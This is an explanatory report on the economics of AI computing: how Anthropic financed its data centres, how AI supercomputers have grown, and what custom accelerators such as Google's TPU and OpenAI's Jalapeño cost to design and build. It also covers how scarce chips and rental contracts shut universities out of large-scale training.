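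Most of the debt backed by Broadcom, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion without its backing pays 8.5%. On $24 billion, the difference of 2.75 percentage points would come to $660 million a year. Not all of that is due to Broadcom's backing, because the lenders who have it also have first claim on the money if something goes wrong.

The five data centres have much the same financial arrangements. Developers borrow to construct the buildings, and a cloud company, Fluidstack, rents them and provides the computing capacity to Anthropic. Google partly protects the lenders if Fluidstack fails to pay. Even so, the $3.2 billion loan for one site, Lake Mariner, has a 7.75% interest rate, probably in part because the buildings could be finished late.

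Such deals commit the developer for years, and many are take-or-pay contracts, so the developer pays for the agreed capacity even if it doesn't use it. By early November 2026, Anthropic had committed to $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, although some of the contracts run for up to 20 years and the company expects to keep growing. Its cash, $131 billion according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), would cover about 15% of the total.

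Observers disagree about what now limits data-centre construction. The Information, introducing a discussion with executives of three specialist cloud companies, called capital the main bottleneck. The Next Web's *AI's power crunch is sending data-centre builders to the banks* names electricity. Epoch concludes from Anthropic's deals that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit for the leading laboratories. These views are more compatible than they appear, because builders now need billions in bank pledges to secure their electricity, according to The Next Web. A power shortage therefore favours the companies with the best credit. Anthropic could raise the money because Google and Broadcom backed much of it. A smaller cloud company without such partners may well find capital harder to get than electricity.

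### The growth of the largest machines

In January 2019 the world's leading AI supercomputer belonged to the US government. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had 27,648 Nvidia GPUs, drew 13 megawatts and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, which was more than 50 times as fast. It had 200,000 GPUs, drew 300 megawatts and used hardware worth an estimated $7 billion.

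*Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates growth rates from the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened. Their speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew 2.5-fold a year, with more chips and better chips contributing equally. Hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year and power 2.0-fold. Dividing the growth in speed by the growth in cost gives only about 30% more speed per dollar each year, so most of the growth in speed came from higher spending.

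The speed of the leading company systems rose 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public (government and university) systems. At those rates, the ratio between them doubles about every two years. El Capitan, the largest public system in the data, reached 22% of Colossus's speed. The companies' share of computing power in the dataset rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to 15%. Machines with mixed ownership made up the rest.

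The data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputers, and a single large addition could change the shares. But governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the missing systems are more likely to belong to companies, and the real shift toward companies may have been larger. The cost estimates are rougher and exclude the building. According to the study, nine out of ten should be within a factor of three of the true figure.

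Later projects are close to the trend. If power needs keep doubling every year, leading sites will go from 300 megawatts in March 2025 to 1.2 gigawatts in March 2027. The delayed Abilene site should reach that size a few months later, and it was already running models for OpenAI in 2026. Amazon built another such site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. According to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, it appears to have more computing power than all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe combined.

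If the trend holds until June 2030, the leading machine will have two million chips, need 9 gigawatts of power and cost $200 billion. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* identifies power as the most likely obstacle, since no existing industrial site uses that much. Companies could avoid needing so much power in one place by spreading a training run over several sites, but they would still have to pay for the chips.

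### Why large training runs end up in a few companies

A large training run is practical only if many chips work on it together. Finishing the 70-billion-parameter model in 60 days takes about 3,000 H100s. Renting them for that time costs $12–15 million, if a provider has that many linked chips free. At the September 2024 price of $250,000 for an eight-chip machine, buying them would cost about $95 million, almost four times the price of Harvard's proposed second cluster. The Kempner Institute's 808 H100s and H200s could complete the run in about seven and a half months if they were used for nothing else.

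Buyers pay more for each useful hour of computing when their chips sit idle. At the same price, each H100 costs about $31,000, including its share of the rest of the machine. Over four years of constant use, that is 89 cents an hour before electricity, buildings and staff. If the chip is idle half the time, each useful hour costs $1.78, and if it is used one hour in ten, $8.90. An AI company can switch its chips to serving customers when a training run ends, but a research group that trains a large model once a year has no such use for them. The problem is much smaller for a shared university cluster, where the queues described earlier keep most of the chips busy.

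Large companies also have an advantage in raising money, partly because they can repay loans by selling what the chips produce. Anthropic's lenders expect to be repaid this way. A wealthy university can borrow at low rates, perhaps lower than the 5.75% on Anthropic's TPUs, but if it publishes its models and papers, it would have to repay the loan from fees, gifts or other research budgets.

Sales also help pay for the next data centre. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or a little over two dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). OpenAI's annualised revenue has risen from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). Better models attract more customers and investors, whose money buys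 more chips to help produce the next models.

AI companies, however, committed to heavy compute spending before they had the revenue to cover it. Anthropic's compute costs grew by 382% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). That implies spending of about $2.1 billion in the same quarter of 2025, when the company's revenue was $1.4 billion. Z.ai's research compute cost nearly seven times its revenue. OpenAI's planned spending of $50 billion for 2026 also exceeds its current annual revenue. Investors covered these gaps because they expected large profits later. Research grants are rarely given in expectation of profit, and this may do more to keep universities out of large-scale training than the price of any particular chip.

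### Cheaper training through better methods

The cost of reaching a given level of ability also falls over time, as researchers choose better training text, write software that wastes less of the chip's capacity and find model designs that learn faster. Better settings alone more than halved the estimated training time for Pythia-1B. Improvements in method, often called algorithmic progress, go further by reducing the FLOP needed to reach the same result.

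Z.ai offers some evidence that a company can follow the leaders on much less money. If it spent at the same rate all year, its research compute in 2025 cost about an eleventh as much as Anthropic's. Yet in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, its model GLM-5.3 matched the scores that the best closed models had reached on a set of cybersecurity tests six or seven months earlier. These tests cover only one field, and Z.ai may have spent far more in 2026. Followers can also learn from the leaders' published work and their models' output, which saves them some research costs. Still, the result counts against the idea that only the largest budgets can produce a strong model.

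Better training methods help academics in absolute terms. Suppose that each year they halve the compute needed for a fixed result. A model that costs $12 million to train today would cost $1.5 million in three years, even if chips became no cheaper. Several universities could then share the expense of an experiment that none of them could consider now.

As with cheaper chips, more efficient methods need not shrink the relative gap, because the leaders benefit from them too. If the leaders' spending on a training run keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, as in Cottier's data, it will be about 14 times as high after three years. With methods that are eight times as efficient, that run would achieve what 110 times the original spending would have bought at the start. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that total spending has also risen across the industry, because usage has grown faster than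 the cost of compute has fallen.

Leading companies are also well placed to find the improvements, because testing new methods takes compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats progress as the product of research labour and the compute for experiments. In one version of the model, with assumed exponents, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. A laboratory with ten times the compute and the same staff would then make only 2.8 times as much progress, so a university group with a good idea can still matter a great deal.

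The group may have trouble proving that the idea works, though. A method that helps a model with 1 billion parameters sometimes makes no difference to one with 70 billion, and the group can afford to test only the smaller model. If it publishes the method anyway, a company can try it at full scale within weeks. Improvements that companies discover and keep to themselves reach universities much later, if at all.

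## What it costs to design a custom AI chip, and when that pays

A company that buys GPUs pays for Nvidia's profit and for circuits that its own programs may hardly use. Designing its own accelerator can cut both expenses, but the company has to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars before it has one working chip. Whether this one-off design cost, called "non-recurring engineering cost", is worth paying depends on how many chips the company will eventually run.

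### Google's first TPU

Google considered special chips for its data centres as early as 2006 but decided against them, because its ordinary computers had enough spare capacity for the few programs that would have benefited. It changed its mind after forecasting in 2013 that, if people used voice search for three minutes a day, recognising their speech with neural networks on ordinary processors would require it to double its data centres. Google then built a chip for inference only, intended to give ten times as much performance for the money as a GPU (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*). It had the chip running after 15 months and kept buying GPUs for training.

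The chip does most of its arithmetic in a grid of 256 by 256 small circuits that multiply 8-bit whole numbers. It first loads a block of the model's parameters into the grid, one per circuit, where they stay while input numbers enter from the left and move one step to the right at each tick of the clock. Each circuit multiplies the passing number by its parameter, adds the product to the sum arriving from above and passes the new sum down. A finished total comes out at the bottom of each column.

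Engineers call such a grid a systolic array. It saves energy because the chip uses each value it reads from memory in 256 multiplications, and reading a large on-chip memory takes much more power than arithmetic. The chip's 65,536 circuits can each do two operations 700 million times a second, for a peak speed of 92 trillion operations per second.

Google gave up flexibility to get this speed. The grid runs at a quarter of its peak speed when both numbers have 16 bits, and it can't do floating-point arithmetic, which almost all training used at the time. The chip also lacks most of the circuitry that general processors use to handle unpredictable programs, so control circuits take up only 2% of its area. In return, an 8-bit multiplication can need as little as a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one.

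Even the size of the grid suits some models better than others. A 600-by-600 block of parameters takes nine passes through the 256-wide grid, or 18 microseconds. A 512-wide grid would need only four passes, but each would take four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds. The larger grid would be slower for this block because much of it would be empty.

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Nvidia K80 GPU and an Intel processor from the same period, using six programs that represented 95% of Google's inference work. Weighted by how much Google used each program, the TPU was about 15 times as fast as the GPU and 29 times as fast as the Intel chip. Across the six programs, the TPU ranged from matching the GPU's speed to being 60 times as fast. Whole TPU servers did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as GPU servers.

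Part of the TPU's advantage came from the need for quick answers. One program had to respond within 7 milliseconds in 99% of cases. Under that limit, the TPU reached 80% of its maximum output, while the GPU reached only 37% because it needs large batches of requests to work efficiently.

Jouppi and colleagues were Google engineers measuring Google's own chip, and they used electricity as a stand-in for cost because the company kept its prices secret. They also left out Nvidia's newer Maxwell GPU because it lacked the protection against memory errors that Google required. On the TPU, four of the six programs spent much of their time waiting for parameters to arrive from memory. The K80's faster type of memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed, but Google could make that change only in a later chip.

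### From specification to working chip

Designing a chip starts with deciding which programs it should run well. Architects then choose the size of its arithmetic units, its memory and the links between them, and simulate the alternatives. A mistake like the TPU's slow memory costs little to fix if someone notices it at this stage.

Engineers next describe the circuits in a specialised programming language. In most modern chips, they write only 20–30% of this code from scratch, according to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. They reuse the rest or license it from other companies. For example, a connection to ordinary memory has to follow an industry standard exactly, and buying a tested design is cheaper than assembling a team to write one.

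Verification, which means checking that the design works as intended, takes up to 70% of the total effort. Engineers run millions of randomly generated tests in simulation and use mathematical proofs for the most critical parts. They also load the design onto large emulators, which imitate the chip at perhaps a thousand times the speed of ordinary simulation. This is fast enough for other engineers to start writing the chip's software before the chip exists, including the compiler, which translates researchers' programs into the chip's instructions.

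Software then converts the circuit description into a physical layout of transistors and wires, following more than 25,000 manufacturing rules for a chip at 3 nanometres. Chipmakers name their manufacturing generations in nanometres, and smaller numbers are newer. Sending the finished layout to the factory is called tape-out. The factory then makes a set of masks, the stencils used to project each layer of the pattern onto silicon. A set costs about $40 million at 3 nanometres, according to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026).

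The first chips come back after two to four months, and a packaging company mounts them on a base that connects them to the rest of the computer. AI chips usually need advanced packaging because they sit beside high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips with very short, fast connections to the accelerator. A single piece of silicon can be at most about 26 by 33 millimetres, so larger designs must also join several pieces.

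The first version of a chip rarely goes into production, as Wong and colleagues note, and each correction after testing needs at least some new masks. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that a corrected version costs $50–100 million and delays the chip by 6 to 12 months. Intel had made 12 versions of its Sapphire Rapids processor by mid-2022 without finishing it, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance*. A company with Intel's sales can survive repeated corrections, but a newcomer may have to abandon the chip. The article attributes the end of particular projects at Meta and Microsoft to such delays.

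### Estimates of the design cost

The highest published figures come from International Business Strategies (IBS), a consultancy. ETNews' *Increase in costs forsmaller micro-processes* reports IBS's estimates for four generations, and Shilov's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports its estimate for the newest. The mask prices come from SemiAnalysis.

| Manufacturing generation | IBS estimate of design cost | Price of one mask set |
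|---|---|---|
| 28 nanometres | About $40 million | Over $1 million |
| 7 nanometres | $217 million | Over $10 million |
| 5 nanometres | $416 million | No figure |
| 3 nanometres | Up to $590 million | About $40 million |
| 2 nanometres | $725 million | No figure |

Software accounts for $314 million of the 2-nanometre estimate and verification for $154 million, together nearly two-thirds of the total. Shilov points out that IBS assumes a large chip from a company that starts with nothing and develops every part itself. Hardly any company works that way. Start-ups license what they can, and established designers can reuse their existing circuits and code.

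The 2022 SemiAnalysis article goes further and calls such industry estimates wrong. SemiAnalysis staff had worked with several start-ups that made advanced 7-nanometre chips for $50–75 million, including design, software and tape-out, which is between a quarter and a third of the IBS figure. SemiAnalysis also puts design costs at over $100 million for Nvidia and $170–260 million for Apple, both of which can reuse much of their existing work.

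Kowatek's *OpenAI’s secret weapon against Nvidia dependence takes shape* may have the most relevant figure for a first AI chip at 3 nanometres. Industry experts told Reuters that designing one version could cost up to $500 million, and that supporting software and hardware might double this. The experts are unnamed and gave an upper limit, so $500 million is better treated as a rough figure for planning than as a measured cost. The true figure for a particular chip could easily be half or twice as much.

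### What Broadcom does

A company can hire a design house, such as Broadcom or Marvell, to do much of this work. The company decides what the chip should compute, and the design house turns that plan into a layout. The design house also supplies ready-made parts, such as the circuits that send data between chips at high speed, and takes the design through manufacturing. It holds the design-software licences for its clients.

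The arrangement saves money because several clients share the same tools and experience. Broadcom's custom-chip group spends an estimated $200–500 million a year on design software, licensed circuits and emulators, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. A company would have little reason to build all of that for one chip. Broadcom also saves time by reusing its own logic in different customers' chips, as Tom's Hardware notes.

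Broadcom, then called Avago, acquired this business in 2013 by buying the chip company LSI (SemiAnalysis, *Broadcom’s Google TPU Revenue Explosion, Networking Boom, VMWare Integration*). Google remains a customer more than a decade after its first TPU. Broadcom has committed to developing and supplying several future generations of the TPU, according to a regulatory filing reported by Converge Digest.

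Broadcom also earns a profit on the chips it supplies. Its margin is smaller than Nvidia's, but it still reduces what a client saves on each chip by not buying from Nvidia.

### How many chips repay the design

The basic rule is a division:

*number of chips needed to break even = one-off design cost ÷ saving per chip*

Suppose a design costs $500 million and each custom chip does the work of a $30,000 GPU for $20,000. The company saves $10,000 per chip, so it breaks even at 50,000 chips. A university cluster of 1,100 chips, about the size of the Kempner Institute's, would save only $11 million, or roughly 2% of the design cost. The saving per chip is an assumption, since companies don't publish what their own chips cost them.

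| One-off design cost | Saving of $5,000 per chip | Saving of $10,000 per chip | Saving of $20,000 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 million | 15,000 chips | 7,500 chips | 3,750 chips |
| $500 million | 100,000 chips | 50,000 chips | 25,000 chips |
| $1 billion | 200,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 50,000 chips |

In the best case, breaking even on the design still takes more than three times as many chips as the university has. At 3 nanometres, no saving per chip would be large enough. Even if the factory made 1,100 chips for free, the university would save $33 million on GPUs, which is less than the price of one mask set.

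The saving depends on how much work each chip does as well as its price. A custom chip that costs $20,000 but does only two-thirds as much work as the GPU saves nothing. Lower electricity use adds little to the saving. At the earlier figures for an H100, a chip that used half the power would save about $500 a year. But efficiency may be worth far more to a company that can't get a larger grid connection, because it lets the company serve more customers from the same building.

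Software adds a yearly cost, because engineers have to write code for new kinds of model and fix the compiler when it fails. A team of 100 engineers at $500,000 each, including overheads, would cost $50 million a year. Over four years, this raises the total from $500 million to $700 million and the break-even point from 50,000 chips to 70,000.

The biggest risk is delay, because Nvidia's chips keep improving. If GPUs provide 30% more computation per dollar each year, the historical rate for leading AI supercomputers, then work that required $30,000 of GPUs requires about $23,000 a year later. The custom chip still costs $20,000, so its advantage shrinks from $10,000 to about $3,000, and the company now needs about 160,000 chips to recover its $500 million. After a second year, the GPU is cheaper. Nvidia could also cut its prices without releasing a new chip.

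Some projects fail completely, and the savings from successful ones have to cover their cost. A company that expects half its designs to reach production should double the break-even number. But a working chip can be worth having even if it saves little, because its owner can bargain harder with Nvidia over the GPUs it still buys.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI, which had relied almost entirely on Nvidia, is the latest large developer to try designing its own chips. In October 2025 it announced that it would design accelerators with Broadcom and install 10 gigawatts of them by the end of 2029 (OpenAI, 2025). The two companies unveiled the first, Jalapeño, in June 2026. OpenAI did the core design, Broadcom handled the physical implementation and networking, and the manufacturer Celestica handled the boards and racks. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is producing the chip at 3 nanometres.

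The chip is built around a systolic array, as the TPU is, but its array can handle smaller blocks of numbers efficiently. Each part of the chip also has quick access to its own share of the high-bandwidth memory. Both choices reduce idle time in the arithmetic circuits, which was the first TPU's main problem.

OpenAI (2026) says that its chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, with help from the company's own AI models. Designing such a chip typically takes one and a half to two years. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out in November 2025. By OpenAI's count, design would have begun around February 2025, but sources told Reuters that month that the company was already finalising its first design, according to The Edge Malaysia's *OpenAI set to finalise first custom chip design this year*. OpenAI may have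 started again, or it may have left early work out of the nine months. The 16-month figure is the safer guide for anyone planning a similar project, though it is still shorter than the typical design time.

Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, says that Jalapeño can run frontier models at half the cost of a GPU (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). If that meant saving $15,000 on a $30,000 GPU, a $500 million design cost would be repaid after about 33,000 chips. But Broadcom sells the chip, so Tan has an interest in the claim, and when he first gave the figure in June, it was based on early samples and a comparison with "typical" AI GPUs (Quartz, 2026).

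Shan and colleagues offer a partly independent check. OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and the SemiAnalysis team watched some of the tests in its laboratory. On several open-weight models, Jalapeño produced more text per megawatt than Nvidia's Blackwell generation. It also did better per megawatt than Vera Rubin, the newer Nvidia system that was just beginning to ship, but the two were almost level per dollar.

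So the 50% saving may hold against Nvidia's previous generation but largely disappear against the current one. This risk to the break-even calculation appeared before OpenAI had the chip in volume, since most production will come in late 2027. Jalapeño could still pull ahead, because Nvidia's results used speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several words at once and the large model checks them, and Jalapeño's did not. Shan and colleagues say that this method cuts the cost of text by a factor of three to five, and that a revised version of the chip, already in the factory, should do about 25% more work per watt. But the tests used short, simple exchanges, which are easier to optimise for than the long tasks of AI agents.

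All these results concern inference. Training also requires a backward pass through the model and constant communication among thousands of chips. OpenAI told Axios (*OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip*, 2026) that Nvidia remains a key partner, especially for training new models, and that OpenAI is considering using its own chips for training too. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* calls the chip "captive", meaning that OpenAI builds it for its own use, so researchers can't order one.

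OpenAI is large enough to make designing its own chip a reasonable gamble. A set of 128 chips and their host computers draws about 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so the 50,000 chips in the illustration would need about 63 megawatts. That is less than 1% of the 10 gigawatts that OpenAI has announced. But scale doesn't guarantee success, and Shan and colleagues observe that Meta's and Microsoft's AI chip programmes have struggled to get started even though they began much earlier.

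### University-designed chips

Universities design chips, including AI accelerators, but they struggle to get access to modern manufacturing. A designer needs the factory's design kit, a package of rules and circuit models for one generation of chips. Factories share these kits under confidentiality agreements and favour their largest customers. Universities get them last, and according to Wong and colleagues they may receive only part of a kit, usually many years after the technology has matured.

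Open-source kits avoid the secrecy but are for even older technology. In 2020 Google and the manufacturer SkyWater published a complete kit for 130-nanometre chips, a technology more than 20 years old, and students can use free design software to turn code into a finished layout. Features at 130 nanometres are over four times as wide as at 28, the generation of Google's first TPU in 2015, so the same circuit takes up roughly 20 times the area. Even that TPU would probably be too large to make in one piece at 130 nanometres.

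Shared production runs make prototypes affordable because several teams put their designs on one set of masks and split the cost. Google paid for some of these runs so that students and hobbyists could have chips made for free, but it has since withdrawn the funding. Sharing also limits the size of each design. If twenty teams shared a $40 million mask set equally, each would pay $2 million and get about 43 square millimetres, a twentieth of the area of the largest possible chip. A team that wants an accelerator the size of a leading GPU would need the whole area and have to pay the full $40 million.

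Within these limits, academics have built impressive chips. Eyeriss, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented in 2016, ran an image-recognition network at 35 pictures a second on about a quarter of a watt. Occamy, from ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna, has 432 processor cores and high-bandwidth memory, but its peak speed of about 6 trillion 8-bit operations per second is only around 1/330 of an H100's. Both projects aimed to test design ideas, which requires only a few working chips. Such ideas can have wide influence, as did the systolic array, which H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1970s.

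Universities would have to work together to get their computing power from a custom chip. In the main example, a consortium needs 50,000 chips, enough for about 45 clusters of 1,100 chips each. It would spend $500 million on the design and $1 billion on the chips. For the same $1.5 billion, it could buy 50,000 GPUs that already run its members' software, without the risk of a failed design.

A cheaper 7-nanometre design, at the start-ups' $75 million, would break even at 7,500 chips if each chip saved $10,000. That is fewer than the 10,000 GPUs that a Swiss researcher expected for the country's universities, but the older technology makes such a saving unlikely. Nvidia's 7-nanometre GPU, the A100, has less than a third of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. If the consortium's first chip were as good as the A100, the consortium would have to make, house and power three of them for less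 than the price of one H100.

AI tools could reduce the cost of design. OpenAI credits them with shrinking Jalapeño's matrix circuits by 10%, and its coding model wrote much of the low-level software that let the chip run other developers' models. A small university team could use similar tools to do work that now takes a large one. The team would still have to buy the masks. At 3 nanometres, masks for a cluster of 1,100 chips cost about $36,000 per chip, which is more than the price of an H100.

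## Who gets the custom chips, and what they do to supply and prices

Universities can't afford to make modern accelerators, but they might benefit from the ones companies make. A company can rent its custom chips to researchers, and each chip it uses itself could leave a GPU for someone else. So far, most custom chips have gone to their designers and to a few AI developers with very large orders.

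### From the factory to the owner

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which has TSMC make them. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that a seventh-generation TPU (TPUv7, or Ironwood) costs Broadcom about $5,000 to make and Google about $12,000 to buy. The estimate of Google's cost is based on Broadcom's profit margin on TPUs, assumed to be roughly 60%, and could easily be a few thousand dollars too high or too low.

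Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the three months to early August 2026, equivalent in computing power to 2 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips rose by about 65% in one quarter and their total computing power doubled, because Broadcom was also switching to faster models. TPUs provide about three-quarters of Google's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* The other hyperscalers still rely mainly on Nvidia, including Amazon, which has the second-largest custom chip programme.

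Broadcom's AI chips brought in $16.7 billion that quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Custom accelerators made up 73% of this, or about $12 billion. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, expects the company to ship $350 billion of AI chips over the next two years, including the networking chips that connect the accelerators. That sum would pay for 14,000 clusters at the price of the one Harvard is considering.

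Those chips will go to very few customers. Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* names Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic alone expects 5 gigawatts of chips in 2027 and another 10 gigawatts in 2028. Tan has an interest in a high forecast, but according to Millward, he told analysts that Broadcom could ship considerably more and had kept its forecast down because customers' data centres might not be ready.

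A company that owns a chip's design pays much less per unit of computing power. The table shows estimated chip prices divided by each chip's speed in H100-equivalents. The B200 figure assumes that this chip, Nvidia's main GPU of early 2025, is as fast as the GB200 version in the earlier comparison.

| Chip | Who pays | Price per chip | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Nvidia's customers | $25,000 | $25,000 |
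| Nvidia B200 | Nvidia's customers | $30,000–40,000 | $12,000–16,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | Google | $9,800–14,700 | $4,300–6,400 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Amazon | $4,000 | $6,100 |

These prices leave out design costs, servers and networks. Even so, Google appears to pay between a quarter and a half of what a B200 buyer pays for the same nominal speed.

An outside customer gets much less of this saving. Anthropic's $34.5 billion TPU deal covers just over a gigawatt. Peddie, in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling*, equates a million Ironwood chips with a little over a gigawatt, so the price would be about $34,500 per chip, including racks and networking, or $15,000 per H100-equivalent. You et al. put a GB200 system at $40,000–50,000 per GPU, or $16,000–20,000 per H100-equivalent. On these rough figures, Anthropic saves between 6% and 25% on equipment, and Google and Broadcom keep much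 of the rest of the saving.

### Which chips outsiders can rent or buy

Google rents TPUs through its cloud business, so researchers can use them if they have a suitable program and enough money. Oracle plans to offer TPUs in its own cloud from 2027, which would make it the first rival cloud company to do so (Hale, 2026, *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute*). Oracle has no accelerator of its own and has built its clusters from Nvidia and AMD chips (IEEE ComSoc, *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*).

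Anthropic is the biggest outside user of TPUs. In 2025 it committed to more than a million of them, mainly for training. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic planned to buy about 400,000 and rent about 600,000 from Google. The rented TPUs alone outnumber the GPUs in Harvard's Kempner cluster by more than 500 to 1.

Google began delivering TPUs to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, didn't name the customers (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). Meta was running AI models on TPUs in its data centres by October (Tom's Hardware, *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*). In April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had named AI laboratories, financial firms and high-performance computing as possible markets. A university supercomputing centre might fit the last category.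 Google has also added two TPU models better suited to private data centres than to the cloud (LeMagIT, 2026, *Puces IA : Google élargit sa gamme de TPU, pour les entreprises*).

But these customers have to wait behind Google. Pichai told investors in July that the company allocates its compute first to research on artificial general intelligence, then to products such as Search and YouTube, and then to cloud customers, as 台灣產經新聞網's *Google 開始銷售 TPU 晶片，正式跨足半導體供應商行列* (2026) reports. Demand had outgrown Google's own capacity, so Google planned to rent more computing power from other companies in the meantime, which put the world's largest owner of AI chips in competition with smaller customers for rented ones.

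Amazon likewise rents out Trainium through its cloud. You et al. estimate that it had probably installed 2–3 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, but about 1.3 million of them were in two data centres that served Anthropic. SemiAnalysis, which they cite, described Anthropic as the only large outside user of the chip. Amazon also needs Trainium chips for its Alexa voice assistant and for Bedrock, its service for running AI models.

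Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA programmes produce far fewer chips than Google's and Amazon's, according to Epoch AI. In 2024 Meta spent just under $1 billion with Broadcom, while Google spent $7–7.5 billion. Both Microsoft and Meta originally designed their chips for their own use, Maia to run the models behind Microsoft's services and MTIA mainly to run Meta's recommendation systems. Broadcom is now increasing production of Meta's custom chips, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

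### One set of factories for GPUs and custom chips

A company that designs its own accelerator still needs another company to manufacture it. TSMC manufactures Ironwood at 3 nanometres and packages it using an advanced method called CoWoS. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs need the same packaging and the same kind of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI tracks how Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon divide the world's supply of advanced silicon, packaging and high-bandwidth memory.

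Market analysts cut their forecast of TPU production in 2026 from about 4 million to about 3 million because TSMC couldn't package enough chips, 台灣產經新聞網 reports. Broadcom's 800,000 chips in one quarter would come to 3.2 million over a year, close to the lower forecast. TSMC is adding capacity, and TrendForce cites a forecast of 5 million TPUs in 2027 and 7 million in 2028. Broadcom and MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, are reserving more space in TSMC's factories to make TPUs.

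When packaging limits production, a TPU can replace a GPU instead of adding to the total. Suppose TSMC can package a million large chips a month and is at full capacity. If Google takes 100,000 of Nvidia's packaging slots, 100,000 TPUs would be made instead of 100,000 GPUs. Total computing power would fall slightly, because Google's Ironwood chip is a little slower than Nvidia's GB200. Real chips differ in how much packaging they need, but a new design doesn't increase supply on its own.

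Custom chips can still increase the world's compute. If electricity is scarcer than packaging, efficient chips such as OpenAI's Jalapeño let a data centre do more work with the same power. Large long-term orders also give TSMC and the memory makers a reason to build new production lines, which could eventually serve everyone. But new lines take years to build, and the companies with reservations will receive the first chips from them.

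### Contracts that favour large customers

The rental market also serves large customers first. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* divides the market by contract length. Short-term rentals run from an hour to about three months and use whatever capacity is left over. Smaller AI companies usually sign for one to three years. The leading AI labs sign for four or five years and take 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, enough for roughly 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs.

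A cloud company has good reasons to prefer the largest deals. One large contract replaces dozens of small ones, so the company needs fewer sales staff. The contract also helps the company borrow cheaply, especially when a hyperscaler signs the lease and passes the compute on to an AI lab.

By March 2026 these customers had left little capacity for anyone else, and buyers had already reserved everything due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis had trouble finding even 64 H100s or H200s, and half the providers it asked had none. Some of the largest neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers, which are what most academic projects need. SemiAnalysis has a financial interest in this market because it arranges some rentals and sells market data, but its staff were trying to obtain these chips themselves.

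In such a market, a provider can demand part of the rent in advance. Some customers were agreeing to pay more than 20% upfront on contracts of four years or longer. At the March price of $2.35 an hour for a one-year contract, 64 H100s would cost about $5.3 million over four years. A 20% prepayment would be a little over $1 million, roughly a tenth of what the median R1 computing department spends on externally funded research in a year. Few grants let a university spend that much on computing it will receive years later.

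The posted price can hide such a shortage. Providers of short-term rentals usually change their prices only occasionally, so when demand rises, their machines are fully booked long before the price rises. A researcher may see an affordable hourly rate but find no machines available at that rate.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Ordinary computer memory made the shortage worse. AI servers need it for their general-purpose processors, in addition to the high-bandwidth memory beside the GPUs. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types were on course to reach four and five times their level a year earlier, according to SemiAnalysis. Server manufacturers then raised their prices by considerably more than their costs had risen, to protect themselves against further increases.

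The rise in memory prices can matter to a small buyer, even if it is small compared with the price of the GPUs. Suppose ordinary memory accounts for 5% of the price of a $250,000 server with eight H100s. If memory becomes five times as expensive, the server costs $50,000 more, before anything the manufacturer adds for risk. A group with a fixed equipment grant of $250,000 could no longer buy it.

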